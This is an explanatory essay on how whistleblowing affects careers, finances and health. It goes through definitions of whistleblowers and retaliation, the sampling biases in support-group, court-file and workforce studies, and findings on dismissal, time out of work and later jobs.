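# What whistleblowing does to careers, finances and health, and what it could cost AI researchers

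## Whistleblowing, retaliation and what counts as a cost

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing in an organisation where they work, or used to work, to a person or body that can act on it. Examples include a nurse who tells a hospital's board that a colleague is falsifying records and an engineer who reports a concealed safety fault to a regulator. Staff are often best placed to notice serious wrongdoing, and many governments now forbid employers to punish them for reporting it. Since the early 1980s, researchers have studied what happens to whistleblowers, including lost jobs, lost income, illness and broken friendships. Much of the disagreement among these researchers comes from how they define a whistleblower and a loss.

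### Who counts as a whistleblower

Whistleblowing is usually defined, following Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that "may be able to effect action". *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of the aftermath and found that researchers still often rely on that wording.

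Someone who resigns before speaking out still counts as a whistleblower. A chief executive who discovers a fraud and ends it does not, because in Near and Miceli's account a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to tell somebody else. Near and Miceli include people whose job is to report problems, such as internal auditors. Their example is an auditor at the US Defense Department who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and said that his employer then transferred him against his will. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe whistleblowing as disclosure that nobody was obliged to make, which would exclude him.

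"Illegitimate" is the broadest term in the definition. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's act is legitimate when its members and society accept that it has the authority to act that way. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. So a whistleblower does not have to be reporting a crime. An employee who discloses that an AI company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised could qualify even if no law required the test. Saying only that the company should spend more on safety would be a suggestion rather than whistleblowing. Near and Miceli accept that this distinction is partly subjective.

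Lawmakers tend to define whistleblowing more narrowly than researchers do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers, applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. Someone a researcher would count as a whistleblower can therefore have no legal protection.

An internal report stays inside the organisation, as when an accountant tells the audit committee about false invoices. An external report goes to a regulator, court, legislator or journalist, as when the same accountant sends the invoices to the tax authority. Some early scholars counted only external reports as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli disagreed, arguing that a report to anyone may be threatening because it shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. They also thought that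 researchers had to study both kinds of reporter to learn whether they fare differently. Many people make both kinds of report. They try an internal channel, go public when nothing changes, and sometimes file a further complaint about how their employer has treated them since.

### Retaliation, formal and informal

In EU law, retaliation is any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified harm to the person who made it. An employer retaliates if it lets a temporary contract lapse because of a report, but not if it dismisses a whistleblower for an unrelated theft. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Bringing understanding to reprisal* (2026), Australia's federal law also covers harm to people suspected of planning a report and harm to third parties, such as a relative whom the wrongdoer harasses at home.

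Formal retaliation, such as demoting an engineer a month after she reports a falsified test, leaves an official record, like the letter in her personnel file. Informal retaliation leaves little or no trace. Her manager might stop inviting her to design meetings, her colleagues might avoid her at lunch, and a former boss might give her a lukewarm reference over the phone. The European Union prohibits both kinds, including dismissal, demotion, ostracism, psychiatric referrals and blacklisting (when other employers in a field refuse to hire someone because of the report).

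Researchers have no agreed scale for comparing these acts. The National Guardian's Office (2020), which supported staff who spoke up in England's health service, pointed out that researchers do not know whether to rank ostracism above or below dismissal, or whether they can simply count retaliatory acts. A count would give a cancelled training course the same weight as a dismissal.

"Informal" also means different things in different studies. *Clean as a whistle* (2019), a guide based on the large Australian and New Zealand research project Whistling While They Work 2, includes stress and disrupted work among the "informal" repercussions of reporting, alongside isolation. Whistleblowers can feel stress even when nobody has retaliated, so a high rate of informal repercussions in this sense doesn't show an equally high rate of informal retaliation.

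### Cost as a difference

Retaliation is something other people do. A cost is a matter of where the whistleblower ends up, and the most useful definition is a subtraction:

*cost of reporting = the person's position had they not reported − their actual position*

A similar idea appears in ISO 37002, an international standard for managing whistleblowing. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, the standard asks organisations to restore whistleblowers to the position they would have held had nobody retaliated. This baseline differs slightly from the position they would have held had they never reported. A whistleblower whose employer behaves impeccably may still lose months of sleep over giving evidence. They are worse off for having reported, but the standard offers no remedy because nobody retaliated.

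Nobody can observe how a whistleblower's life would have gone if they had stayed silent, but researchers can estimate it with a matched comparison between whistleblowers and similar people who did not report. Comparing whistleblowers with their own past is simpler but can be badly misleading, because their circumstances might have changed even if they had said nothing. Whistling While They Work 2 describes the case of Dennis Gentilin, who worked on a currency options desk at National Australia Bank where colleagues were misreporting trades. He took his concerns to a senior manager, who ignored them, and raised them again a year later. Within days, another analyst at the bank found that the losses were even larger, and they eventually came to $360 million. Gentilin stayed at the bank for 12 more years. If he had kept quiet the second time, the scandal would probably have broken anyway, and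 he would still have been on the desk, with no record of a second objection.

Three invented cases show how the subtraction works.

Suppose that an employer dismisses a woman earning $60,000 a year for reporting fraud, and that she finds a job at $72,000 after eight months. If her old salary would have stayed flat, she loses $40,000 in pay while out of work and earns $4,000 extra in the next four months, so she ends the first year $36,000 behind. She then gains $12,000 a year, which means she breaks even at the end of the fourth year and is $72,000 ahead by the end of the tenth. The dismissal was still retaliation, and the eight months may have been miserable, but the long-run financial cost is negative. That result depends on what she would have earned had she not reported the fraud. If recruiters were already courting her and she would have moved to a $72,000 job anyway, the report did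 not produce the gain, and she never recovers the pay she lost while out of work.

Real cases seldom include evidence of how the whistleblower's career would otherwise have gone. Sally McDow, another of the whistleblowers in *Clean as a whistle*, headed compliance for a division of an Australian energy company and disclosed that managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. The company dismissed her, she took legal action, and it settled after 18 months. She later became a principal consultant in governance and risk, but her new job title isn't enough to tell whether she is better or worse off, because that depends on where her old career would have taken her.

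Now suppose that a man on the same $60,000 reports wrongdoing and keeps his job, but his managers never promote him. His pay does not fall, so a comparison with his own past shows no loss, and his personnel file contains no punishment. If he would otherwise have won a promotion worth $10,000 a year at the end of the second year, he has lost nothing after one year, $30,000 after five and $80,000 after ten. But if only half of comparable colleagues win that promotion, his expected loss is half as large, and he can never be sure that he would have been promoted. Stalled careers show up in comparisons between groups but are very hard to see in any one person's history.

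The last case is someone who was already ill, or already in dispute with the employer, before reporting. Suppose a man scores 12 on a depression questionnaire (higher is worse) before he reports and 18 a year later. If his illness would have taken him to 15 anyway, reporting added three points. If he would have recovered to 8, it added ten. His earlier illness doesn't make the later harm less real, but the harm has to be measured from the score he would have had if he hadn't reported.

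Harm that follows a workplace dispute is harder to attribute to whistleblowing. A manager who was already preparing a disciplinary case might have dismissed the employee with or without a report. But the dispute may have begun when the employee first complained about the wrongdoing, in which case it should count as part of the whistleblowing. Whistling While They Work 2 dealt with part of this problem by asking managers whether each reporter already had an employment issue, a disciplinary process or a conflict with management or colleagues. Under the EU directive, once a person shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. That seems fair when the employer holds most of the files. Researchers cannot use the same rule, because they would then attribute to the report every dismissal that an employer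 failed to justify.

### Where the harm comes from

Even a well-measured cost leaves open what caused it. There are at least five candidates.

- The wrongdoing itself can do damage. Gentilin spent the year between his two approaches to the senior manager doubting his own moral judgement.
- The employer's reaction includes retaliation of both kinds, and also clumsy handling by people who meant no harm.
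- A legal fight takes money and time, and keeps the events alive for as long as it lasts.
- Unemployment removes income and routine, whatever the reason for the job loss.
- Publicity attaches a person's name to the case, sometimes against their wishes. The bank never revealed Gentilin's identity, but the media found it in court documents.

One harm can lead to another. A dismissal leads to unemployment and often to a lawsuit, and the lawsuit brings publicity. The same symptom can also have several causes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that stress, isolation and falling performance may follow from reprisal, but also from the anxiety of making a disclosure, the silence during a confidential investigation, or a justifiable but badly timed management decision. An agency might move a whistleblower to another team for protection, and the whistleblower might reasonably see the move as punishment.

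The source of a whistleblower's harm matters because different harms need different remedies. Anti-retaliation law can restrain an employer, but it does much less for someone whose main problem is long-term unemployment and who needs income or a new job. When the legal fight itself causes the harm, a right to sue may make it worse. If the wrongdoing made someone ill, staying silent would not have prevented the illness. The source of harm also affects how well findings about one group apply to another. For example, a specialist whom many companies want to hire may avoid most of the harm of unemployment but still suffer all the harm of publicity.

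Each source of harm needs its own comparison group. To isolate the effect of unemployment, a researcher would compare dismissed whistleblowers with people who lost similar jobs for other reasons. For the legal fight, the comparison group would be people suing their employers over something else, and for the wrongdoing, it would be colleagues who saw the same thing and said nothing. A researcher who compared whistleblowers with the general workforce would attribute all of these effects to the decision to report.

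### Kinds of loss and the passage of time

The losses fall into four kinds: work (the job, and prospects in the field), money (earnings, savings and legal bills), health (mental and physical), and relationships (with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues). *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, instead separates reduced earnings, direct expenses, time spent on the disclosure, and intangible costs such as damage to health. Time is a useful addition, since hours spent assembling evidence may displace paid work or time with family. But the study covered only people who had left their role because of the disclosure, so its figures exclude those who stayed and were passed over for promotion.

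Whistleblowing can also harm the whistleblower's family. Edirisinghe and colleagues list partners who lose jobs and children whose schooling suffers. They also list gains, including promotion and peace of mind, which a full account has to subtract from the losses.

The date of measurement can also reverse a conclusion. After one year, the dismissed woman is $36,000 down and the man who kept his job has lost nothing; after ten, she is $72,000 ahead and he may be $80,000 behind. Edirisinghe and colleagues point out that Bowen and colleagues (2010) treat effects one to three years after a disclosure as long-term, while Smaili and Arroyo (2022) call anything within three years short-term. Measuring at one, five and ten years after the first report, internal or external, would avoid this inconsistency. One year is enough to catch a quick dismissal and the initial shock, though McDow's claim would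 still have been open. Five years leaves time for a lawsuit to end and a new job to begin, and ten gives some idea of whether a loss is permanent.

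## Who is in the studies, and why their results differ

In an American study from the 1990s, employers had fired or forced out 69% of the people who reported wrongdoing internally. In an Australian survey about a decade later, only 22% of reporters said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly. Both results can be correct, because the researchers found their participants in very different places. The disagreement goes back at least to 1996, when Near and Miceli reviewed the existing research in *Whistle-Blowing* to see whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. They thought that myths about whistleblowing survived partly because scholars from several fields had not combined their perspectives.

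Most researchers have found whistleblowers through support organisations, court files or surveys of whole workforces. The choice of source affects their results at least as much as the questions they ask.

### People who asked for help

Joyce Rothschild, a sociologist at Virginia Tech, published the American study with Terance Miethe in 1999. In an interview with Joshi (2005), *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, she explained how she found participants. In the early 1990s, *Parade* magazine ran a short article on whistleblowers that gave the toll-free number of a support service run by a man in Maryland. Nearly 1,000 people called him, and he shared their numbers with Rothschild. Those callers became the basis of her sample. The study eventually covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers".

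Rothschild said that everyone agreed to talk once they were convinced that her team really were university researchers, so refusals did little to distort the sample. The distortion came earlier, because some whistleblowers called a support service after reading about it and others had no reason to call.

This study is very probably the source of the often-repeated figure that 69% of about 300 whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, which some versions credit to the University of Pennsylvania. The percentage and outcome match Rothschild's result for internal reporters, and the smaller sample size may be a count of internal reporters alone. The popular version leaves out the external reporters, about 84% of whom were fired or forced out. More importantly, it doesn't mention the support line. The 69% describes people who sought help, so an employee can't use it to estimate their chance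 of losing their job if they report something.

The 69% is also a raw share. The silent observers could serve as a comparison group, but the figure doesn't account for how many of them lost their jobs too.

Kenny and colleagues recruited in a similar way, starting with advocacy groups and their own contacts, then asking participants to suggest others. They interviewed 58 whistleblowers and 17 experts, such as lawyers and leaders of advocacy groups, between April 2017 and March 2018, and surveyed 92 whistleblowers between March and June 2018. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support organisation in Washington, helped with the survey, so Americans and public servants are heavily represented among the respondents.

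Kenny and colleagues report that 63% of their respondents had been dismissed, but they surveyed only people who had left their role, so this figure can't be compared with Rothschild's 69%. Their respondents had also been unusually persistent, with 90% having raised their concern more than twice. The survey excludes people who mentioned a problem once, got a sensible answer and went back to work.

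The sample is small, and even fewer people answered the questions about money. Sixty gave their earnings both before and after the disclosure, and forty estimated their legal costs. Even in a random sample, a share of about two-thirds among 60 people would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Kenny and colleagues say they would have needed about 120 respondents for finer comparisons and 200 for stronger results. Kenny and Fotaki later published the survey in a journal as *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* (2023), so the two publications are one body of evidence.

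British researchers have used advice-line files. Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing* covers 1,000 people who called the charity's confidential line, many of them still unsure whether or how to raise a concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, analysed 868 cases from a UK advice line. Advisers write these files while a case is going on, so the files depend less on memory than interviews held years later. But they cover only people who felt they needed advice, and they normally end when the caller stops ringing.

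### How recruitment changes a percentage

Suppose that 100 people report wrongdoing and 20 of them come to serious harm. A support group reaches half of those 20, because they need lawyers, money and company, but only 2% of the other 80. A researcher who surveys the group's members will find 10 people who came to serious harm and, on average, 1.6 who did not. Even if every member answers honestly, the share harmed in the sample will be 86% (10 ÷ 11.6), when the true share is 20%.

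The general rule needs two quantities. Let *p* be the true share of reporters who come to serious harm, and let *r* be how many times likelier the group is to reach a harmed reporter than an unharmed one. Then:

*share harmed in the sample = rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)*

In the example *r* is 25, since 50% is 25 times 2%. With *r* fixed at 25, very different true rates produce samples that all look alarming:

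| True share badly harmed | Share badly harmed in the group's sample |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 94% |

A bigger sample doesn't help, because surveying ten times as many members would still give the wrong figure, 86%, only with a smaller margin of error.

The same formula can be used to estimate the true rate of job loss from a survey result. If people who had lost their jobs after reporting wrongdoing were 25 times as likely as others who reported it to call the number in *Parade*, Rothschild's 69% would be consistent with a true rate of about 8%. If they were five times as likely, the true rate would be about 31%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the 69% alone is consistent with a very wide range of risks.

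Kenny and colleagues argue that their sample is biased in the other direction. Whistleblowers who can be found through advocacy groups may be better connected than others who left their roles, and may get more support from the groups and from each other. If so, the survey understates what a typical whistleblower who left their role loses. There is some evidence for this, as 21 of the 48 respondents who answered a question about help with legal fees had received some.

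The sample in the selection example overstates how common serious harm is, but it can also understate how much harmed people lose. Suppose each harmed reporter loses $70,000 with the group's help and $100,000 without it. The 20 harmed people lose $85,000 on average, but the researcher sees only the ten members and reports $70,000.

That understatement depends on members' cases having been no worse than other whistleblowers' to begin with, which seems doubtful. A person with an eight-year lawsuit and a ruined career has much more reason to join a support group than one who resigned and found a similar job within a month. Kenny and colleagues have no data from outside these networks, so they cannot show which effect is larger. The tendency for people with worse cases to join probably affects average losses more, since a handful of extremely expensive cases can raise an average substantially.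 But Kenny and colleagues may well be right about whistleblowers who are both isolated and badly harmed.

### Court files and background checks

Researchers can find whistleblowers through court files instead of support groups. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, started from a list of suits that whistleblowers had filed against firms between 1994 and 2012 under the US False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered. The researchers read the court documents, looked up the whistleblowers' careers on a professional networking site, and ran background checks through a commercial database of public records.

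The number of people falls sharply along the way.

| Stage | Number | What Dey and colleagues used it for |
|---|---|---|
| All suits on the list | 5,138 suits | How rewards affect the number and outcome of suits |
| Suits with court documents | 1,926 suits | The alleged fraud and who reported it |
| Employees who filed those suits | 1,635 people | The starting point for tracing individuals |
| Employees with background checks | 1,168 people | Averages before and after the suit |
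| Employees with online career profiles | 89 people | Their next job and their latest job |
| Employees matched to a colleague | 86 people | The estimated effect on income, debts and divorce |

The income loss of about 8.6% is based on 86 matched pairs, though readers could mistake it for an average over the "up to 1,168 whistleblowers" mentioned earlier in the paper's summary. The 3,132 observations in the ten-year analysis are yearly records of just 172 people.

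To form the pairs, Dey and colleagues looked for someone who had worked at the same company at the same time in a similar position, was probably of a similar age and was preferably of the same gender. They then compared how the two people's circumstances changed after the suit:

*estimated effect = change for the whistleblower − change for the colleague*

If a whistleblower's income measure falls from $75,000 to $74,000 while the colleague's rises from $75,000 to $80,000, the estimated effect is a loss of $6,000. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences design. It removes anything that affects both people equally, such as a recession or trouble at the company they shared. It can't remove differences between them that change over time. Dey and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell whether the colleague knew about the alleged fraud or had a different personality from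 the whistleblower.

"Income" here means the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lives. A whistleblower who loses half their salary but stays in the same house therefore shows no loss, while one who moves to a cheaper area to be near grandchildren shows a loss unrelated to the suit. These errors might roughly cancel out across thousands of people, but 86 pairs is a small sample for such an indirect measure.

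Among the 1,168 people with background checks, average neighbourhood income barely changed, from $75,592 in the year before the suit to $75,556 in the year after it. The loss appears only when whistleblowers are compared with matched colleagues. The colleagues' neighbourhood income may have risen while the whistleblowers' stayed the same, or the 86 whistleblowers in that comparison may differ from the rest of the 1,168. Dey and colleagues chose all 86 from publicly traded companies because they expected to find better matches at large employers.

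Results for particular ranks are even weaker. The group with career profiles includes only six senior managers, so any statement about how senior whistleblowers fare is based on those six.

Some whistleblowers are missing for reasons related to their outcomes. Roughly 2,500 further suits from the period remained under seal, or secret by court order. In some of these, the whistleblower had persuaded the judge to keep the seal, typically because they still worked for the company they had accused. Leaving out people who kept their jobs makes the outcomes look worse. But people with new jobs have more reason to maintain an online career profile than people who have given up looking, which would make the 89 careers look better.

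Dey and colleagues also used the court documents to tally whistleblowers' own accounts of retaliation, covering 897 employees who had reported internally before suing. They put the share fired at 37%, but that is 505 firings out of 1,355 entries, and one person could describe several kinds of retaliation. If each firing belongs to a different person, employers fired 56% of the 897. Adding the 99 who quit, again assuming no overlap, brings the share who left to 67%.

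That is close to Rothschild's 69%, although everyone in the court sample had also reported externally by suing. Their agreement makes both figures more believable for people in serious conflict with an employer. We can infer little from them about other people who report, since someone whose employer listened and fixed the problem would seldom end up in either sample.

Dey and colleagues had good reason to want more cases. They cite Dyck and colleagues (2010), who found that 14 of the 17 employee whistleblowers (82%) in their corporate fraud cases had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. They also cite Brickley (2003), who reported that in reviews of complaints by two whistleblower organisations, over half the people said their employer had fired them. Those complainants, like Rothschild's callers, had already turned to someone for help.

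### Surveys of whole workforces

In a workforce survey, researchers ask employees in general whether they have seen wrongdoing, whether they reported it and what happened next, so the results include the many reporters who are unknown to any support group or court.

The first Whistling While They Work project surveyed public servants across Australia. *The mistreatment of whistleblowers* (2011) describes its largest survey, for which researchers sent 23,177 questionnaires and received 7,663 replies from public servants in 118 agencies. Respondents were given a list of about 39 kinds of wrongdoing. They marked those they had observed in the previous two years, chose the most serious, and said whether they had formally reported it and to whom. They could count telling a union, a peer support officer or a counselling service as a report. They then said whether managers or co-workers had treated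 them badly.

In the study, 22% of whistleblowers said that management or co-workers had treated them badly. The other 78% said that both had treated them well or no differently. The project's leader, A. J. Brown, said in an announcement published by Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) that the 22% figure was still too high but much lower than expected.

An American survey produced the same number a few years later. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* summarises the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 45% of US workers had observed wrongdoing, 65% of those workers had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. The retaliation rate had risen by 46% since 2009, which implies that it was about 15% that year. Because the rate changed so much in two years, it is a poor guide to American workplaces in 2026.

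These percentages also show how broadly researchers use the word "whistleblower". Multiplying 45% by 65% gives 29%, so nearly three in ten American workers had reported something, and about 6% of all workers had done so and experienced retaliation. By contrast, Dey and colleagues' full list of suits, covering 19 years, contains 6,181 whistleblowers nationwide. Most people in the workforce surveys had probably told a manager about something like a false expense claim or a bullying colleague. Their experiences have little in common with those of the whistleblowers in the suits.

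In the second Australian project, whistleblowers fared much worse. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* describes research on 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. The research found that 42% of whistleblowers were treated unfairly and 81.6% experienced some negative repercussion. The 81.6% includes stress and disrupted work, so it is not a retaliation rate.

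The 42% is nearer in meaning to the earlier 22%, but it doesn't show that treatment became twice as bad, because the first project covered only public agencies and the second also included businesses and not-for-profit organisations. Sources also word the 42% finding differently. Third Sector describes these whistleblowers as treated "unfairly", while Global Legal Post's *Whistleblower cases end rather badly…for the whistleblower* describes them as treated "badly" by their organisations. A whistleblower who waited nine months for the result of an investigation might well call that unfair without feeling that anyone had treated them badly.

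Across these surveys, between about a fifth and two-fifths of people who reported wrongdoing describe bad treatment or retaliation. That is the best available estimate of how risky an ordinary report is, but it is also biased, because a survey sent to an organisation's current staff cannot reach people who have left.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 reporters come to serious harm, and that 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 have left by the time of the survey. The survey can then reach 8 harmed people and 72 others, so it finds a rate of 10%, half the true one. If the same departure rates applied to the Australian 22%, the true rate would be about 39%. These departure rates are invented and fairly severe, yet the corrected figure is still well below what the support-group studies suggest. It also covers any bad treatment, whereas Rothschild's 69% counts only people who lost their jobs.

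It is harder to tell which way other errors bias the results. Two-thirds of the Australian questionnaires never came back. People with a grievance may be more likely than others to respond, or they may be too wary of their employer to put anything in writing. The two-year window leaves little time for slow harms, such as a stalled career, to appear. Some reporters also escape retaliation only because nobody finds out who they are, so their experience is of little use to someone whose name will come out.

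The workforce surveys are the better guide for somebody deciding whether to tell a manager about a routine breach. The samples of litigants and support-group members are more relevant to somebody who has already been dismissed and is about to go to court, because the workforce surveys are far too reassuring for a person in that position. The hardest case is somebody who knows about something serious, has not yet told anyone outside the organisation and can't tell which group they will end up in. Neither kind of study followed people from that point onwards.

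### Following the same people over time

Most whistleblowing research lacks a measurement from before the report. Two kinds of study would supply one. In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, ideally starting before any of them has reported anything. In a registry study, they link a list of whistleblowers to existing records, such as tax or hospital files.

Edirisinghe and colleagues note that researchers have concentrated on the periods before and during whistleblowing, although more now study the aftermath. Vandekerckhove and Phillips criticize earlier research for mainly treating whistleblowing as a single decision to speak or stay silent. When survey questions refer to "the report", respondents have to describe what may be months or years of repeated reporting as one event.

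Without earlier measurements, researchers have to rely on what people remember and what they believe caused their troubles. Kenny and colleagues asked respondents how many hours they had spent on their disclosures, and warned that the answers were indicative rather than exact. People are unlikely to remember their health or marriage of eight years ago more precisely, particularly if they have since told the story many times to lawyers and journalists.

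Dey and colleagues' data come closest to a panel study. They assembled the data afterwards from dated public records, so they could compare periods of one, five and ten years before and after each suit without relying on anyone's memory. But as they point out, public records don't show depression or anxiety. The records also don't show who cut off contact with a whistleblower.

Better studies are difficult partly because they can require so many participants. At the rates in the 2011 American survey, a manageable panel of about 3,100 workers would include 200 who had reported something and experienced retaliation. But if only one worker in 1,000 took a serious matter to a regulator or a court during the study, finding 200 of them would require a panel of 200,000. Linking an agency's list of complainants to tax and hospital records would be far cheaper, though it would miss everyone who reported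 only to their employer.

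## Job loss and the return to work

Dismissal is the easiest career loss to count, because it happens on a specific date and is usually recorded in a letter. Resignations under pressure, demotions and stalled careers are harder to detect, and researchers sometimes combine several of these into one figure.

### How whistleblowers lose their jobs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers fraud cases reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 27 of them, an employee exposed the fraud. Ten of these employees stayed anonymous, and 14 of the other 17 (82%) suffered a serious setback. That includes setbacks of any kind, such as a major change of duties, so the share who lost their jobs may be lower.

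The 17 cases are also a mixed group. One executive appears in connection with two companies. A vice-president at HealthSouth received a 27-month prison sentence, so he would probably have lost his job however the fraud had come out. The new chief executive of ICG left within a month of forcing the company to disclose its problems, and another company hired him as chief executive within a year. He wasn't a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, since he had the authority to act. But one of the three employees counted as keeping their position won $2.3 million in a wrongful dismissal suit. With so few cases, reclassifying one changes the result by about six percentage points.

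The ten anonymous cases could move the share with a serious setback much further. It would fall to 52% (14 of 27) if all ten employees kept their jobs undisturbed, and rise to 89% if their employers identified and punished all ten. Five of the 17 named cases also involved wrongful dismissal suits, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those companies had fired the employees for reporting or the employees had reported in revenge for being fired.

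Dey and colleagues write that about 45% of the employees who reported internally before suing left the company soon afterwards, and that about a fifth met no retaliation. Like their 37% for firings, these are shares of 1,355 entries rather than of 897 people. Someone who met no retaliation should have only one entry, so the 275 entries recording no retaliation represent 31% of the people.

Among the other 622 people, there were 505 firings and 99 resignations. If each of those happened to a different person, 97% of the whistleblowers who described any retaliation had left their employer. Even if everyone who resigned is also counted among the fired, the share is 81%. People who faced retaliation and ended up in court were seldom only threatened or demoted, though this may be partly because those who kept their jobs had less reason to sue.

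Kenny and colleagues found a different mix among their 92 respondents:

| Outcome | Dey and colleagues, 897 people who later sued | Kenny and colleagues, 92 people who had left their role |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | up to 56% | 63% |
| Resigned | up to 11% | 28% |
| Demoted or given lesser work | up to 9% | 62% |
| No retaliation | 31% | not reported |

The percentages in the last column add up to 153% because many respondents experienced more than one of these outcomes. At least 23 of the 92 must have been both demoted and dismissed. The survey covered only people who had left their role, either by leaving the organisation or by moving within it, so the 63% describes how they left, not how likely a whistleblower is to lose their job.

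The large gap in demotions probably reflects how the researchers gathered their information. Kenny and colleagues asked people directly about changes in their employment. Dey and colleagues could record only what a whistleblower's lawyer had put in a complaint, and a lawyer whose client has been fired has less reason to mention an earlier demotion.

The line between resigning and being dismissed is also blurred. American courts recognise "constructive discharge", in which an employer makes conditions so intolerable that a resignation counts as a dismissal. Dey and colleagues classified two similar lawsuits differently. A man who had reported misuse of government property said that his employer harassed him and gave him inferior duties for which he had no training. He resigned, and the researchers recorded him as forced to quit. A woman who had reported a road builder's inflated bills said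 that harassment and threats led to her constructive discharge, and they recorded her as fired. Adding firings and forced resignations together is therefore safer than relying on either number alone.

### Careers that stall

Kenny and colleagues interviewed several people who stayed with their organisation but lost any chance of advancement, and often had their responsibilities reduced. They describe this as a common form of retaliation, but none of these studies gives a rate for stalled careers.

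A count of dismissals and resignations can miss whistleblowers whose careers were disrupted while they remained employed. University of Galway's *Case Studies*, a collection meant to help other people who have spoken out, describes two such cases among British health workers. Annie Norman, a nurse in the Scottish Highlands, raised concerns about understaffing in 2010. Her employer redeployed her nine times over six and a half years, and she did not get a permanent post until 2018. Kim Holt, a consultant paediatrician in London, warned with three colleagues that a badly run children's clinic was putting patients at risk. She then spent four years on leave.

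People who speak out after leaving a company can't be dismissed or demoted by it, but their careers can still stall. Yaël Eisenstat, Facebook's former head of election integrity, published an article in 2019 alleging that the platform let political operatives mislead voters through its advertising tools. According to HR Grapevine's *Whistleblowers blow whistle on consequences of whistleblowing* (2025), she says her career then stalled for years. Her account may well be right, but nobody knows which jobs she would otherwise have got.

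Researchers could measure stalled careers by comparing promotions. Dyck and colleagues did this for journalists who had exposed corporate fraud, comparing 17 of them with 154 others who held the same positions at the same outlets. Three years later, 24% of the journalists who broke the stories had moved up and 6% had moved down. Among their peers, 22% had moved up and 26% had moved down. These journalists were not whistleblowers, because they exposed organisations they didn't work for, and the result suggests that revealing a fraud doesn't harm a person's career when the accused company isn't their employer. A similar comparison for employees who reported wrongdoing and stayed would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

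### How long they are out of work

Dey and colleagues found an average gap of 1.1 years between the job at the accused company and the next one. Kenny and colleagues found an average of three and a half years out of work. Much of the difference disappears when both averages cover the same kinds of people.

The figure of three and a half years covers only respondents who had been unemployed. The average across all respondents was about two years, which suggests that roughly 57% of them (two divided by three and a half) had been unemployed at some point. The 1.1-year figure already includes people who moved straight into another job, such as the five senior managers with usable dates, whose average gap was zero. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.1 years and about two.

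The rest of the gap could easily come from people who are missing from the career profiles. Dey and colleagues could calculate a gap for 80 people, all of whom had a next job to list. Suppose we add 20 whistleblowers who deleted their profiles, or never made one, and who have been out of work for an average of 5.6 years. The average for all 100 is then two years:

*(80 × 1.1 + 20 × 5.6) ÷ 100 = 2.0*

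The 20 extra people are hypothetical, but adding them shows that both studies can be accurate if a minority of whistleblowers never return to work. Kenny and colleagues' survey is skewed in the opposite direction because it left out people who reported something and stayed in the same job.

The two groups also had different kinds of employers. The career profiles cover people from publicly traded companies, whereas public servants made up much of the survey sample. A sales manager who leaves one company can usually apply to its competitors, but a military officer or a specialist in a government agency may have trained for work that only one employer offers.

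The 1.1-year figure may be too low even for the people it covers, because 21% of the whistleblowers with profiles went into self-employment. Some will have built a real business, but "independent consultant" is also a common way to fill a gap on a career profile, and it would count as a return to work even before the person had any clients. For somebody who has just been dismissed, a year is better treated as an optimistic estimate than a typical one. The average also differed by rank, at 1.4 years for rank-and-file employees and 0.9 years for middle managers, though the samples are small.

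### What kind of job comes next

Some whistleblowers get their old job back. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that findings by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which investigates retaliation complaints, have led to reinstatement and back pay. Holt went back to her London clinic in 2011 and later won several promotions. To return, she needed help from her husband and a trade union, and some pressure from journalists. By then a different health service organisation had taken over the clinic. She could hold out for four years partly because her employer had to keep paying her and her husband had a good income.

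Most of the whistleblowers whose careers Dey and colleagues traced went to work elsewhere. The researchers judged each person's next job, and the latest job on their profile, against the one at the accused company:

| Compared with the old job | Next job | Latest job, about eight years on |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 31% | 43% |
| Equivalent | 21% | 15% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
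| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |

At first, 52% went to a job at least as good as their old one, and about eight years later 58% had such a job. These results are much better than the usual stories about whistleblowers suggest, but they are quite uncertain. The share who were worse off at first could be anywhere from 10% to 47%, depending on what happened to people in the self-employed and unknown groups.

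The later figures are harder to interpret, because people normally advance over eight years. A 35-year-old analyst who is still an analyst at 43 has an "equivalent" job but may have missed two promotions. To judge whether 43% in better jobs is good or bad, we need to know how many similar people moved up over the same period. Dey and colleagues could have made that comparison using their matched coworkers, but they used this group to study finances and divorce and did not report how the coworkers' careers had gone.

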